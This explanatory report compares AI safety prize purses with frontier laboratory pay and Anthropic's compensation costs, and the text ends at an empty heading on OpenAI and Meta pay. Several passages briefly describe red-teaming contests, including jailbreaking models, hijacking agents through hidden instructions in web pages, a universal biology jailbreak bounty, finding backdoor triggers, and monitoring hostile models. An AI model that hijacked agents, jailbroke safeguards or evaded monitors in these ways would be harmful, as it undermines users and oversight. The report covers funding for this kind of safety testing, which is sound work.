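# AI safety prizes compared with frontier laboratory pay and compute spending

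## What is a prize meant to buy, and why compare it with pay and compute?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by acting on goals their makers did not intend. Researchers are paid mostly through salaries and grants, but some of the money comes as prizes. A charity, company or government agency offers a prize by promising cash to whoever delivers a specified result.

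Many of the people who could deliver such results are also recruited for well-paid jobs at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them). These companies spend over a million dollars a year per employee on average, and tens of millions of dollars a day on compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run models. AI safety prizes run from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions in total. The comparison matters because if a prize draws nobody away from other work, its money has bought nothing new, though the prize may have achieved something else.

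### Prizes, grants and bounties

*Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, separates inducement prizes from recognition prizes. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or ranks best in a contest. An example from AI safety is SafeBench, a competition for new tests of the risks from AI models, run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). SafeBench drew nearly a hundred submissions and paid $250,000 to eight winners, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel prize, rewards work already done, with no goal announced beforehand.

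A funder chooses who receives a grant and pays it before the work starts, and the recipient keeps the money if the work fails. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a typical arrangement in AI safety, in which twelve evaluators advised the investor Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make in a single round.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. A software company might offer a few hundred dollars for a minor security flaw and far more for a serious one. Two people who find different flaws both get paid, so a bounty hunter worries less about rivals than a prize entrant does. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar contest in AI, which offers $300,000 in prize money for tactics that "jailbreak" leading models, or get them to ignore their safeguards.

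The purse is the total money that a prize offers. It can differ from the largest single award, which in SafeBench was $50,000, and from the sum that the sponsor pays out. XPRIZE (2026), a foundation that runs large competitions, announced awards worth $4.55 million in an $11 million contest for wildfire technology. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours, but it paid nothing because no vehicle finished.

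### Who pays when the work fails

Sponsors like prizes because a prize pays only for results, as DARPA's unspent million shows. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, classes them as "pull" funding, as opposed to "push" funding, which is paid up front. The sponsor of a prize does not have to guess what the research will cost or which applicant is the most capable. Entrants know their own methods and costs better than any funder, and they decide for themselves whether to compete.

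The economist Brian Wright set out the limits of that advantage in a 1983 model, which Challenge Works summarises. Prizes do better than grants or contracts when research costs are uncertain, but when the work is incremental and likely to succeed, the funder should pay someone to do it. Prizes are best suited to work that is neither routine nor highly speculative.

Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, say one benefit of government competitions is that they shift the risk of failure to the participants. Suppose an attempt at some result costs $1 million and works one time in five. A funder who backs attempts with grants will spend $5 million, on average, for each success. A sponsor who offers a $1 million prize will spend only $1 million, and the teams that fail will bear the other $4 million, on average.

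Entrants who cared only about cash and knew their odds would not spend $1 million for a one-in-five chance of winning it back. To attract them with cash alone, the sponsor would have to offer at least $5 million, which would eliminate most of the saving. A cheap prize therefore works only if entrants have better odds than the funder supposed, overestimate their odds, or want something besides the money.

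Entrants sometimes behave as if the purse were a minor consideration. According to Challenge Works, teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. Prize organisers call total spending by entrants divided by the purse "leverage", and here it was about ten. Sponsors tend to quote such figures with pride, but this one also means that the entrants as a group could recover no more than a tenth of their money from the prize.

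OscarD (2026) warns in *AI safety prizes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a would-be innovator may be too poor or too cautious to finance research on the chance of winning later. The essay suggests combining push funding, which is paid up front, with pull funding, which is paid for results. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the contest researcher Philip Brookins raised a related worry that losers, having already spent time and materials, may not enter another contest. He suggested partly reimbursing a wider set of participants. Both remedies shift some of the risk back to the sponsor and reduce what the sponsor saves by offering a prize.

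Prizes can also be wasteful, because teams competing for a single prize have a reason to hide their interim findings and may duplicate each other's work. To reduce this waste, OscarD suggests giving smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures, on condition that the team shares what it found.

### When a prize suits the problem

OscarD gives three conditions under which prizes work well. First, nobody can predict the winner; if one candidate is the obvious choice, the funder should pay that candidate in advance. Second, solutions are easy to verify, as with mathematical proofs, which are usually far easier to check than to find. Third, the sponsor wants publicity and can get it, because a reputational boost draws more effort than the money alone would justify. Public contests are a poor fit for sensitive areas.

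Other lists overlap with this one. McKinsey's *Using prizes to spur innovation* lists a clear objective, a fairly large number of potential solvers, and participants willing to bear some of the cost and risk. A former European Commission official told the National Academies workshop that the Commission also looks for a topic that is easy to communicate, achievable in a reasonable time, and open to many approaches.

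Practitioners disagree about how prizes should relate to markets. Before launching a prize, Nesta, the British innovation charity behind Challenge Works, asks whether solutions will be commercially viable after the contest. The economic historian Zorina Khan, the sceptic at the workshop, argued that market success is itself the most valuable prize, and that prizes work best for activities that markets do not drive. AI safety looks closer to Khan's case than to Nesta's. Some safety tools have paying customers, but a proof that a dangerous model behaves as intended may have few buyers, so an entrant who spends heavily on one cannot count on recovering the money through later sales.

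This is mostly rule of thumb. Challenge Works, which has reason to favor prizes, concedes that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that the literature relies on historical case studies. The Congressional Research Service reports that researchers have systematically evaluated only a small number of competitions.

How well AI safety meets the conditions depends a great deal on the part of the field. OscarD's most promising candidate is compute verification, because a sponsor can specify in technical detail the devices and methods it needs to let outsiders confirm what a data centre's chips are doing. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also has some checkable puzzles. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put up $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had tampered with. AI control, which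 tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is hostile, falls somewhere in the middle. A contest could score how reliably a weak supervising model flags the malicious actions of a stronger one.

Alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is much harder to write rules for. OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. If the rules are badly specified, entrants will satisfy them without solving the intended problem, which wastes the prize money and may draw entrants away from more important work. A panel of expert judges avoids rigid criteria, but entrants can then tailor their entries to the judges' preferences. This seriously limits prizes in AI safety, because the problems that are easiest to write rules for may not be the most important ones.

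### Three things a purse might redirect

Even a well-specified prize has an opportunity cost for entrants, which is what they give up by working on it instead of their best alternative. In AI, that alternative can be lucrative. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter *Transformer*, puts the median salary of US professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the subject. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim adds that access may tempt people more than money does, since outsiders cannot see how the newest models work. A cash prize doesn't provide that access, but a sponsor could also offer compute or access to models.

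People who leave a laboratory to pursue a prize can lose shares as well as salary. Technology companies commonly pay part of their compensation in shares that employees receive in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves early loses the shares not yet received, which are called unvested equity. Someone who resigns with $2 million in shares due next year loses that $2 million, in addition to anything they then spend on renting chips.

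How much a sponsor must pay depends on what it wants to redirect. One researcher's time costs the least, but even that price varies widely, because a graduate student might give a contest some evenings or a summer without giving up much, while a senior laboratory employee might have to resign.

A team costs more than its members' combined salaries because it also needs compute for experiments and people to manage the work. Its members must either get their employer's consent or leave together, and they must agree on how to split a prize they may not win.

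A laboratory's allocation of staff and compute is a different kind of target, because executives decide it. If they redirect people and chips, they give up whatever the company expected to gain from using them elsewhere, which may include its place in the race to build the next model. A prize is only one possible incentive for redirecting them. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

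One current prize targets a small part of what frontier laboratories do. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes an offer of $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get these laboratories to help check one another's safety before deployment. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival laboratory as a contractor to lend expert staff, compute and AI tools. Tallinn has committed at least $5 million. The prize is tiny beside a laboratory's budget, but it only has to make lending some staff and chips worth the trouble to a company that may have its own reasons to want its competitors inspected.

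### Why purse divided by salary settles little

Dividing the purse by a laboratory salary gives the number of researchers the prize could hire. But the sponsor is not hiring anyone, and an entrant considers at least three things that this ratio leaves out.

A prize's value to an entrant depends first on the chance of winning. SafeBench's $250,000 works out at roughly $2,500 per submission, which is a fairer measure of what a typical entrant could expect than the total. Entrants' view of their chances also changes as they work. Columbia Business School describes mathematical models by the economist Marina Halac and her coauthors in which nobody knows at the outset whether the goal is possible, as is normal for open problems in AI safety. In these models, the longer contestants work without a result, the more pessimistic they become and the more likely they are to quit.

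Extra cost means only what the entrant spends because of the prize. An academic who was going to build a safety test anyway only has to fill in a form to submit it, so a small prize is enough to attract them. But that prize also buys very little, since, as OscarD acknowledges, a prize will not necessarily have caused the work that wins it. The entrants who are cheapest to attract are often the ones whose plans the prize has not changed.

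The last omission is everything an entrant gains apart from the purse. Mayhem, a program that finds and repairs software flaws, won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and later brought its makers defence contracts of $8 million and $45 million, according to CSET. Entrants can also gain recognition, and Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* that medals mattered more than money in a century of English agricultural contests. Gains like these help explain how a US government agency offered a purse of only $20,000 for software that reviews licence agreements and got three solutions it was able to license.

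A prize too small to compete with a salary might still be useful for signalling, recruiting or agenda setting. Signalling means showing something credibly, such as an entrant's quality to employers and investors, or a sponsor's priorities to the field. Recruiting means bringing in people who did not work on the problem before, which was one of the European Commission's stated reasons for starting its prizes. Agenda setting means changing which problems researchers work on, whether or not they compete for the money. This can happen when a contest's scoring method becomes the standard test for a field. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, conclude that the available evidence suggests prizes can shape the direction of science in this way. Money may still matter for all three uses, if only to get a new prize noticed. When a commenter on OscarD's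 essay proposed a "Nobel prize for AI safety" whose main reward would be prestige, another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money can help to bootstrap the prestige.

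## How large are AI safety purses, and how large could a government's be?

Most AI safety purses would not pay for one frontier laboratory employee for a year. Of the fifteen in the table below, eleven come to $300,000 or less, and the median is $250,000. A contest with no fixed or known total is ranked by its top reward or by the money known to have reached entrants. A dash marks an unknown figure.

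| Prize | Sponsor and year | Task | Purse | Largest single award | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Safety Prize | Centre for AI Security and Access, 2026 | Monitor AI harms and test AI safety in African settings | $10,000 | – | – |
| Early Arena contest | Gray Swan | Jailbreak a set of AI models | $40,000 | $500, plus shares of pools | – |
| Backdoor puzzle | Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | Find hidden triggers in models | $50,000 | – | – |
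| Bio bug bounty | OpenAI, 2026 | Find a universal jailbreak for biology | No fixed total | $50,000 | – |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan | Break the safeguards of AI agents | – | $9,262 (one entrant's total) | At least $53,700 |
| Award to the Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | None set beforehand | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Write essays on AI timelines and risk | $225,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 |
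| Inverse Scaling Prize | Research group backed by Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Find tasks that larger models do worse | $250,000 | $100,000 offered, $5,000 paid | $55,000 |
| SafeBench | Center for AI Safety, 2024–25 | Build new safety tests | $250,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | Alignment Research Center, 2022 | Get a model to report what it knows | No fixed total | $50,000 offered, $20,000 paid | $274,000 |
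| Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Gray Swan and AI companies, 2026 | Hijack AI agents with hidden instructions | $300,000 | – | Open until 2 November |
| Manchester Prize, round 2 | UK government, 2024–26 | Use AI to speed up clean energy | £1 million | £1 million | – |
| Cyber Grand Challenge final | DARPA, 2016 | Automate cyber defence | $3.75 million | $2 million | – |
| Laboratory inspection prize | Jaan Tallinn and others, 2026 | Get laboratories to check one another | $5–20 million | – | – |
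| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA and ARPA-H, 2023–25 | Find and fix software flaws with AI | $30.9 million | $4 million | At least $22.5 million |

The list is a selection, and a different one could easily change the median. Without the Manchester Prize and the two DARPA contests, which are not mainly about making AI systems safe, the median falls to $150,000. The mean would be far more misleading, because the AI Cyber Challenge alone accounts for over half the money.

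### How sponsors divide the smaller purses

The $10,000 purse for AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* may have to cover two tracks, one for monitoring AI harms in communities and one for safety evaluations suited to African conditions. An even split would leave $5,000 for each.

The $50,000 Jane Street puzzle covered several models, each with its own hidden trigger. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a write-up by the entrant tushard that includes the firm's post-contest update, reports that about 15 people found the trigger in a warm-up model. Three people fully solved one of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. If the rules tied money to each model, Jane Street may have paid out less than it offered.

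Gray Swan, the security company that runs the Arena contests, divides its purses much more finely. In the $40,000 contest, it offered $500 to each of the twenty people with the most jailbreaks and $100 to each of the first fifty to score any rating points. Another $10,000 rewarded speed. The remaining $15,000 went to pools of $3,000 per model, shared by everyone who broke that model. Contestants broke one model 1,723 times, so each break earned $1.74.

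Gray Swan also ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Entrants attacked AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Five entrants tied on 924 successful attacks and were ranked by speed. First place paid $2,000, and other awards brought the winner's total to $7,332. The person in fourth place made $9,262, the most in the top ten, according to the results Gray Swan published. Together the top ten collected about $53,700.

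Gray Swan's largest contest so far opened in October 2026 with a $300,000 purse. Entrants try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will read during a task, such as a web page. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, which means much of the money comes from companies that make the kind of product being attacked. If Gray Swan splits this purse as it split the earlier ones, no entrant will win close to $300,000.

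OpenAI's bio bug bounty, by contrast, concentrates its money on one rare result. In July 2026 the company doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets its model to reveal restricted biological information. NDTV reports that the programme, which began as a limited challenge, is now permanent, and that OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial findings. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement before testing. The programme's total cost depends on how many people succeed.

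### What sponsors promise and what they pay

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran a contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) in early 2022. ELK is the problem of getting a model to answer honestly when it knows something that its human overseers cannot easily check. The group offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposed method. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid $70,000, with $20,000 as the largest award. Over the whole contest, the group received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The average full prize was about $7,800, less than a sixth of the advertised maximum.

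The gap was wider in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers offered up to $250,000: a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. After two rounds and more than 80 submissions, they judged that no entry deserved a grand or second prize. They gave eleven third prizes, worth $55,000 at the advertised rate, or 22% of the purse. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant of $49,500 to the research group FAR AI to support the contest, much closer to the $55,000 than to the $250,000 advertised.

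Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid out its full purse, as did SafeBench. Open Philanthropy wanted essays that could change its views on when transformative AI might arrive and how much catastrophic risk it would bring. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and six winners, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. These prizes add up to the $225,000 given in Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

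A sponsor should expect to spend the whole purse if judges simply pay the best entries, but may spend only part of it, or nothing, if entrants have to reach a set standard. DARPA paid nothing in its 2004 desert race because no entrant met the standard. An advertised purse with a high standard is worth less to an entrant, and costs the sponsor less, than the same purse awarded by ranking. This is one reason to be wary of comparing prizes by their advertised size.

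The average payout per entry is a rougher but more useful comparison. SafeBench paid roughly $2,500 per entry, the Worldviews Contest about $1,700, ELK about $1,400, and the Inverse Scaling Prize less than $700. These averages include both strong and weak entries, so a good researcher could reasonably expect more.

A few sponsors pay entrants before they compete. In Amazon's 2025 tournament for safer AI coding models, each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud computing credits, and the winners received more, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Each team's $250,000 exceeded the entire purse of the Worldviews Contest, though it was effectively a grant, with the prize awarded separately.

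### The AI Cyber Challenge: $4 million, $20 million or $30.9 million?

Reported figures vary for the largest purse in the table, that of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. When the White House announced the challenge in August 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported nearly $20 million in prize money. A DARPA official put the prizes at $18.5 million, and the White House said small businesses would get a further $7 million so that they could compete fairly.

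ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined the AI Cyber Challenge in March 2024. It committed $20 million to the prizes and to putting the resulting tools into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By that August, DARPA (2024) was reporting a cumulative total of $29.5 million. The following summer, DARPA (2025) advertised $8.5 million, which covered only the final round. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* gave only the $4 million grand prize.

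Seven semifinal winners received $2 million each, or $14 million in all. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the awards in the final as $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, which brings the total for the two rounds to $22.5 million. The other $7 million of the $29.5 million is probably the $7 million promised to small businesses in 2023.

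At the final, the two agencies added $1.4 million for teams that get their tools into real infrastructure software, bringing the total on offer to $30.9 million. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agencies will release the $1.4 million in stages, only as teams show that important infrastructure organisations are adopting the tools. The agencies could therefore end up paying slightly less than the total.

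Team Atlanta, the winner, earned $6 million across the two rounds, 1.5 times the largest single award. Finalists outside the top three each earned $2 million. DARPA says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, a combined $150,000 per team. Nearly 40 systems entered the semifinal, so the $22.5 million comes to over $560,000 per entry, more than 200 times the figure for SafeBench.

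Whether this counts as an AI safety prize is debatable. The challenge paid for AI that makes other software safer, and a team could win without learning anything about how to keep an AI system under control. The White House nevertheless presented it alongside AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Under a narrower definition, the only multimillion-dollar purse in the table would be the laboratory inspection prize, which private donors fund.

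### One round of grants

Funders of AI safety spend far more through grants than through prizes. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners launched in 2025, is a fair comparison because it funds the kind of work that many of these contests try to attract. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project could also offer computing resources and help from AISI's researchers.

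The eleven smallest entries in the table total about $1.6 million, counting only one top reward for OpenAI's bounty. That is less than four average Alignment Project grants, even if a pound is counted as one dollar.

The same difference can appear within one funder's spending. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risks that the funder had not paid for. Schukraft notes that Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research over three years. The grants were worth 84 times the award.

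A grant has to cover salaries for the length of a project, while many people enter essay contests in their spare time. Even so, comparing the sums suggests that few funders have tried to make prizes a main source of income for researchers. The grants may not continue. Applications to the Alignment Project have closed, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

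### What US law allows

Governments have much more money than the charities behind most of these contests, and U.S. law puts few limits on the size of a prize. Congress passed the main statute, 15 U.S.C. 3719 (*Prize competitions*), as part of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. It lets the head of any federal agency outside the legislative branch offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. A prize can reward the solution to a defined problem, bring neglected ideas to wider attention, or encourage contestants to learn new skills.

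Two thresholds apply as the money grows:

- A competition may not award more than $1 million without the approval of an agency head.
- A competition may not offer more than $50 million until 30 days after the agency has given written notice to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee.

Neither of these is a cap. The $50 million rule gives the committees time to object, but the section does not require their consent.

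Funding is the harder constraint. An agency cannot announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the whole purse or an outside source has committed the money in writing. This requirement weakens the appeal of paying only for results. If an agency wants to offer $100 million for a result it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of arriving, its expected cost is $10 million, but it must have the full $100 million before it can publish the rules. The money stays available until the agency spends it, so the prize can at least remain open for years.

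OscarD points out that a philanthropist with high investment returns gains by paying a prize later instead of a grant now, and guesses that this could easily more than double the money's value. A government agency that has to set aside appropriated funds would not normally get that benefit.

The law lets agencies accept contributions to a purse from companies, charities and state governments, but an agency may not give a donor special consideration in return. A frontier laboratory could help fund a federal safety prize on those terms. If the laboratory also entered, its employees could not judge the prize, because judges may not work for a participant or have a financial interest in one. This rule could make a panel hard to fill, since many of the field's experts work for a few companies.

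Eligibility is narrower than in most AI safety contests. To win cash, a company or other private body must be incorporated and have its primary place of business in the United States, and an individual must be a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. An alignment researcher in London could win a prize from the Alignment Research Center but not one under this section. Federal employees cannot win for work done as part of their jobs, which would rule out the government's own AI testers.

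The government may not acquire rights to a participant's intellectual property without the participant's written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA required finalists to publish their systems as open-source software to accept their prizes. A safety prize could set similar terms so that every laboratory can use the winning method.

Section 3719 leaves some agencies' separate powers intact. NASA's own prize law has the same thresholds of $1 million and $50 million. The Defense Department has to notify Congress only after it awards a contract or other agreement above a certain value, and has 15 days to do so. That value is $10 million in one edition of the U.S. Code and $20 million in a text current to November 2026, so Congress appears to have raised it.

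Agencies have mostly stayed far below these thresholds. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that federal agencies ran more than 840 competitions after 2010 and offered over $280 million. That is an average of about $333,000, close to the median purse in AI safety. The money offered each year under the 2010 act grew from $247,000 in fiscal year 2011 to over $30 million in 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge alone offered about as much as all the prizes under the act in 2016.

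### The AI Grand Challenges Act

A bill now before Congress would push agencies towards larger prizes. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act in February 2026 with Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. The Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would require the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, to run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. That minimum is four times the median purse in the table.

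Congress Docket, which summarises bills, lists robustness, interpretability and safety among the eligible subjects, along with agriculture, education, manufacturing, space and about a dozen others. The act would require the NSF to run only one challenge, for breakthroughs against cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. The NSF could therefore comply without offering any prize money for AI safety.

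The bill would also add less than it seems to, because its prizes would operate under section 3719, which already gives the NSF the legal power to offer them. The sponsors describe funding from other agencies, companies, charities and state and local governments, but mention no new appropriation. The bill would newly require the NSF to set up a programme within a year, consult other agencies, and publish targets and methods for checking success. Those duties could still matter, since the NSF would need to face the specification problem directly if it had to write success measures for interpretability.

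Its prospects look poor. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*. LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the new bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced, and that the House has an identical bill. AIP's science policy news page, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), still showed no further action in June 2026.

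A second bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, also includes grand challenge prizes. Its 2024 version got further, passing the Senate committee on a voice vote. But MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes those prizes as a way to speed up industry's use of AI, in combination with fields such as quantum technology. The bill addresses safety through standards and testing instead.

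### A plausible range for a government purse

Britain has committed to AI prizes for longer than the United States has, but for smaller sums. The *Manchester Prize* (2023), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes a decade-long programme for AI that serves the public good. Its first round covered energy, environment and infrastructure, and the second offers £1 million for AI that speeds the move to a net-zero energy system. Neither was about AI safety. One £1 million grand prize a year would total about £10 million over the decade, well under half of what the Alignment Project awarded in a single round.

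DARPA has offered larger purses, and they have grown since its $1 million desert race. In 2016, the top three places in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated defence systems, paid $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Announces Preliminary Winner Of Automated Cyber Defense Exercise*. The AI Cyber Challenge later offered a total of $8.5 million for its top three. Prize money for the finals therefore slightly more than doubled in nine years. Most of the remaining growth came from paying teams before the final.

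On these precedents, a government could plausibly offer between $1 million and about $30 million for an AI safety prize. The lower figure matches the pending US bill and, in pounds, the Manchester Prize. The upper figure is much less certain because it depends on one contest, which two agencies backed. Entries in that contest were also unusually easy to score, because the organisers could plant flaws in real software and count how many each system found and fixed. Nobody yet knows how to do this for alignment. Governments may have paid larger prizes in other fields, so the $30 million figure reflects what they have done in AI and cybersecurity rather than the most they could offer.

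A US agency could offer a prize of up to $50 million without the 30-day wait if it had the money. For a larger prize, finding the funds would be much harder than waiting. A $1 billion prize, which OscarD's essay mentions half in jest, would be about 32 times the AI Cyber Challenge's purse, and section 3719 would require the agency to have all the money, or written commitments for it, by the day it announced the prize. A more realistic way to fund a very large public prize may be for private donors to supply most of the money while an agency writes the rules and appoints the judges.

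## What do frontier laboratories spend on staff and compute?

The best evidence on what a frontier laboratory spends comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it a week later. Evidence on other laboratories is patchier. OpenAI's figures come from leaks and the accounts of a British subsidiary, and Meta's come from press reports about individual job offers.

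### The average cost of an Anthropic employee

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is roughly $323,000 per employee for the quarter, or $1.29 million a year. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives a nearly identical average of $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year.

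Anthropic's staff costs were about 3.5 times as large as a year earlier, mostly because its headcount had grown by about 170%. The average cost per employee rose by only about 30%, from roughly $1 million a year.

Few employees will be paid close to this average. Personnel costs include benefits and payroll taxes as well as salaries and bonuses, and the average combines executives and sought-after researchers with office staff. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was stock-based compensation, the accounting cost of shares and options the company has promised staff. Without it, the average falls to about $460,000 a year, broadly in line with the salaries Anthropic advertises. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior rank.

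Rapid hiring distorts the average in the other direction, making it too low, because the headcount of 5,300 at the end of the quarter includes people who had only just arrived. If headcount grew at a steady rate through the year, Anthropic employed about 4,700 people on average during the quarter, and each cost about $1.45 million a year. Fortune (2026) gives a much lower headcount of "more than 2,500". Dividing the same bill by 2,500 gives over $2.7 million per person.

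### Equity that the average leaves out

The $1.29 million average also excludes the largest part of what Anthropic has promised its staff in shares. Anthropic grants restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares once two conditions are met. According to NDTV Profit, the employee has to keep working for the company, in most cases for four years to earn the whole award, and the registration statement for the public offering has to take effect.

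A company records the cost of RSUs that depend on a listing only once it considers the listing probable. Anthropic did not yet consider its listing probable on 30 June 2026, so it had recorded no cost for its RSUs, although staff had been earning them for some time.

If the offering had closed that day, Anthropic would have immediately recognised $2.9 billion of expense on these equity awards for work already done, and another $23.7 billion over a weighted average of 2.1 years. Its other equity awards had about $3.1 billion of cost still to be recognised.

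Spreading $23.7 billion over 2.1 years gives about $11 billion a year, or roughly $2.1 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Adding that to the reported $1.29 million would take the average above $3 million. The estimate is crude because some RSUs go to people who are not employees and the cost will not fall evenly across the period. Anthropic has also approved more grants since June, which would raise the average.

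The US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November 2026, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began the next morning at $111.50, and the shares closed at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The completed offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's Turkish report *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*. Now that it has listed, Anthropic should start booking the RSU cost in its accounts for the fourth quarter of 2026. The $23.7 billion is the figure for the end of June, so the eventual charge may be quite different.

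Even a complete accounting charge can understate what shares become worth to the employees who receive them. A company generally measures the cost of an RSU by the share's value on the day of the grant and does not increase it if the price rises. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for some current and former employees to sell shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Someone who received $1 million of RSUs at that price would have held RSUs worth about $3.75 million, before tax, at the end of the first day's trading.

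### What staff own, and when they can sell it

Many Anthropic employees also hold options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. On 30 June, they were worth $98.2 billion on paper. The average fixed price was $2.89 a share, a small fraction of a share's estimated value. Staff had already earned $50.1 billion of the options, and the remaining $48.1 billion was unvested.

That comes to about $9 million of unvested options per employee, but the average is almost useless for estimating any one person's holdings. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and people who joined early could get options at much lower prices than later recruits. The filing does not disclose most individual holdings, so a few hundred people could own most of the value, and many recent hires could have no options.

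Anthropic staff also cannot sell all their shares immediately. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders face restrictions on sales for up to 180 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. According to IBTimes UK, eligible holders may sell a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Someone with $5 million of shares covered by these terms could sell $500,000 at the start and another $1.75 million after the results, if the price held.

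Anthropic's leaders have reportedly worried about how this wealth will affect the company. Fortune, citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. According to Free Press Journal, Axios also reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about keeping employees who are committed to the mission when so much money is involved. Once staff can sell their shares, some may no longer need to work, and others may be able to afford a lower-paid job elsewhere, including in AI safety. It's too early to know how many will leave for either reason.

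### Pay at OpenAI and Meta

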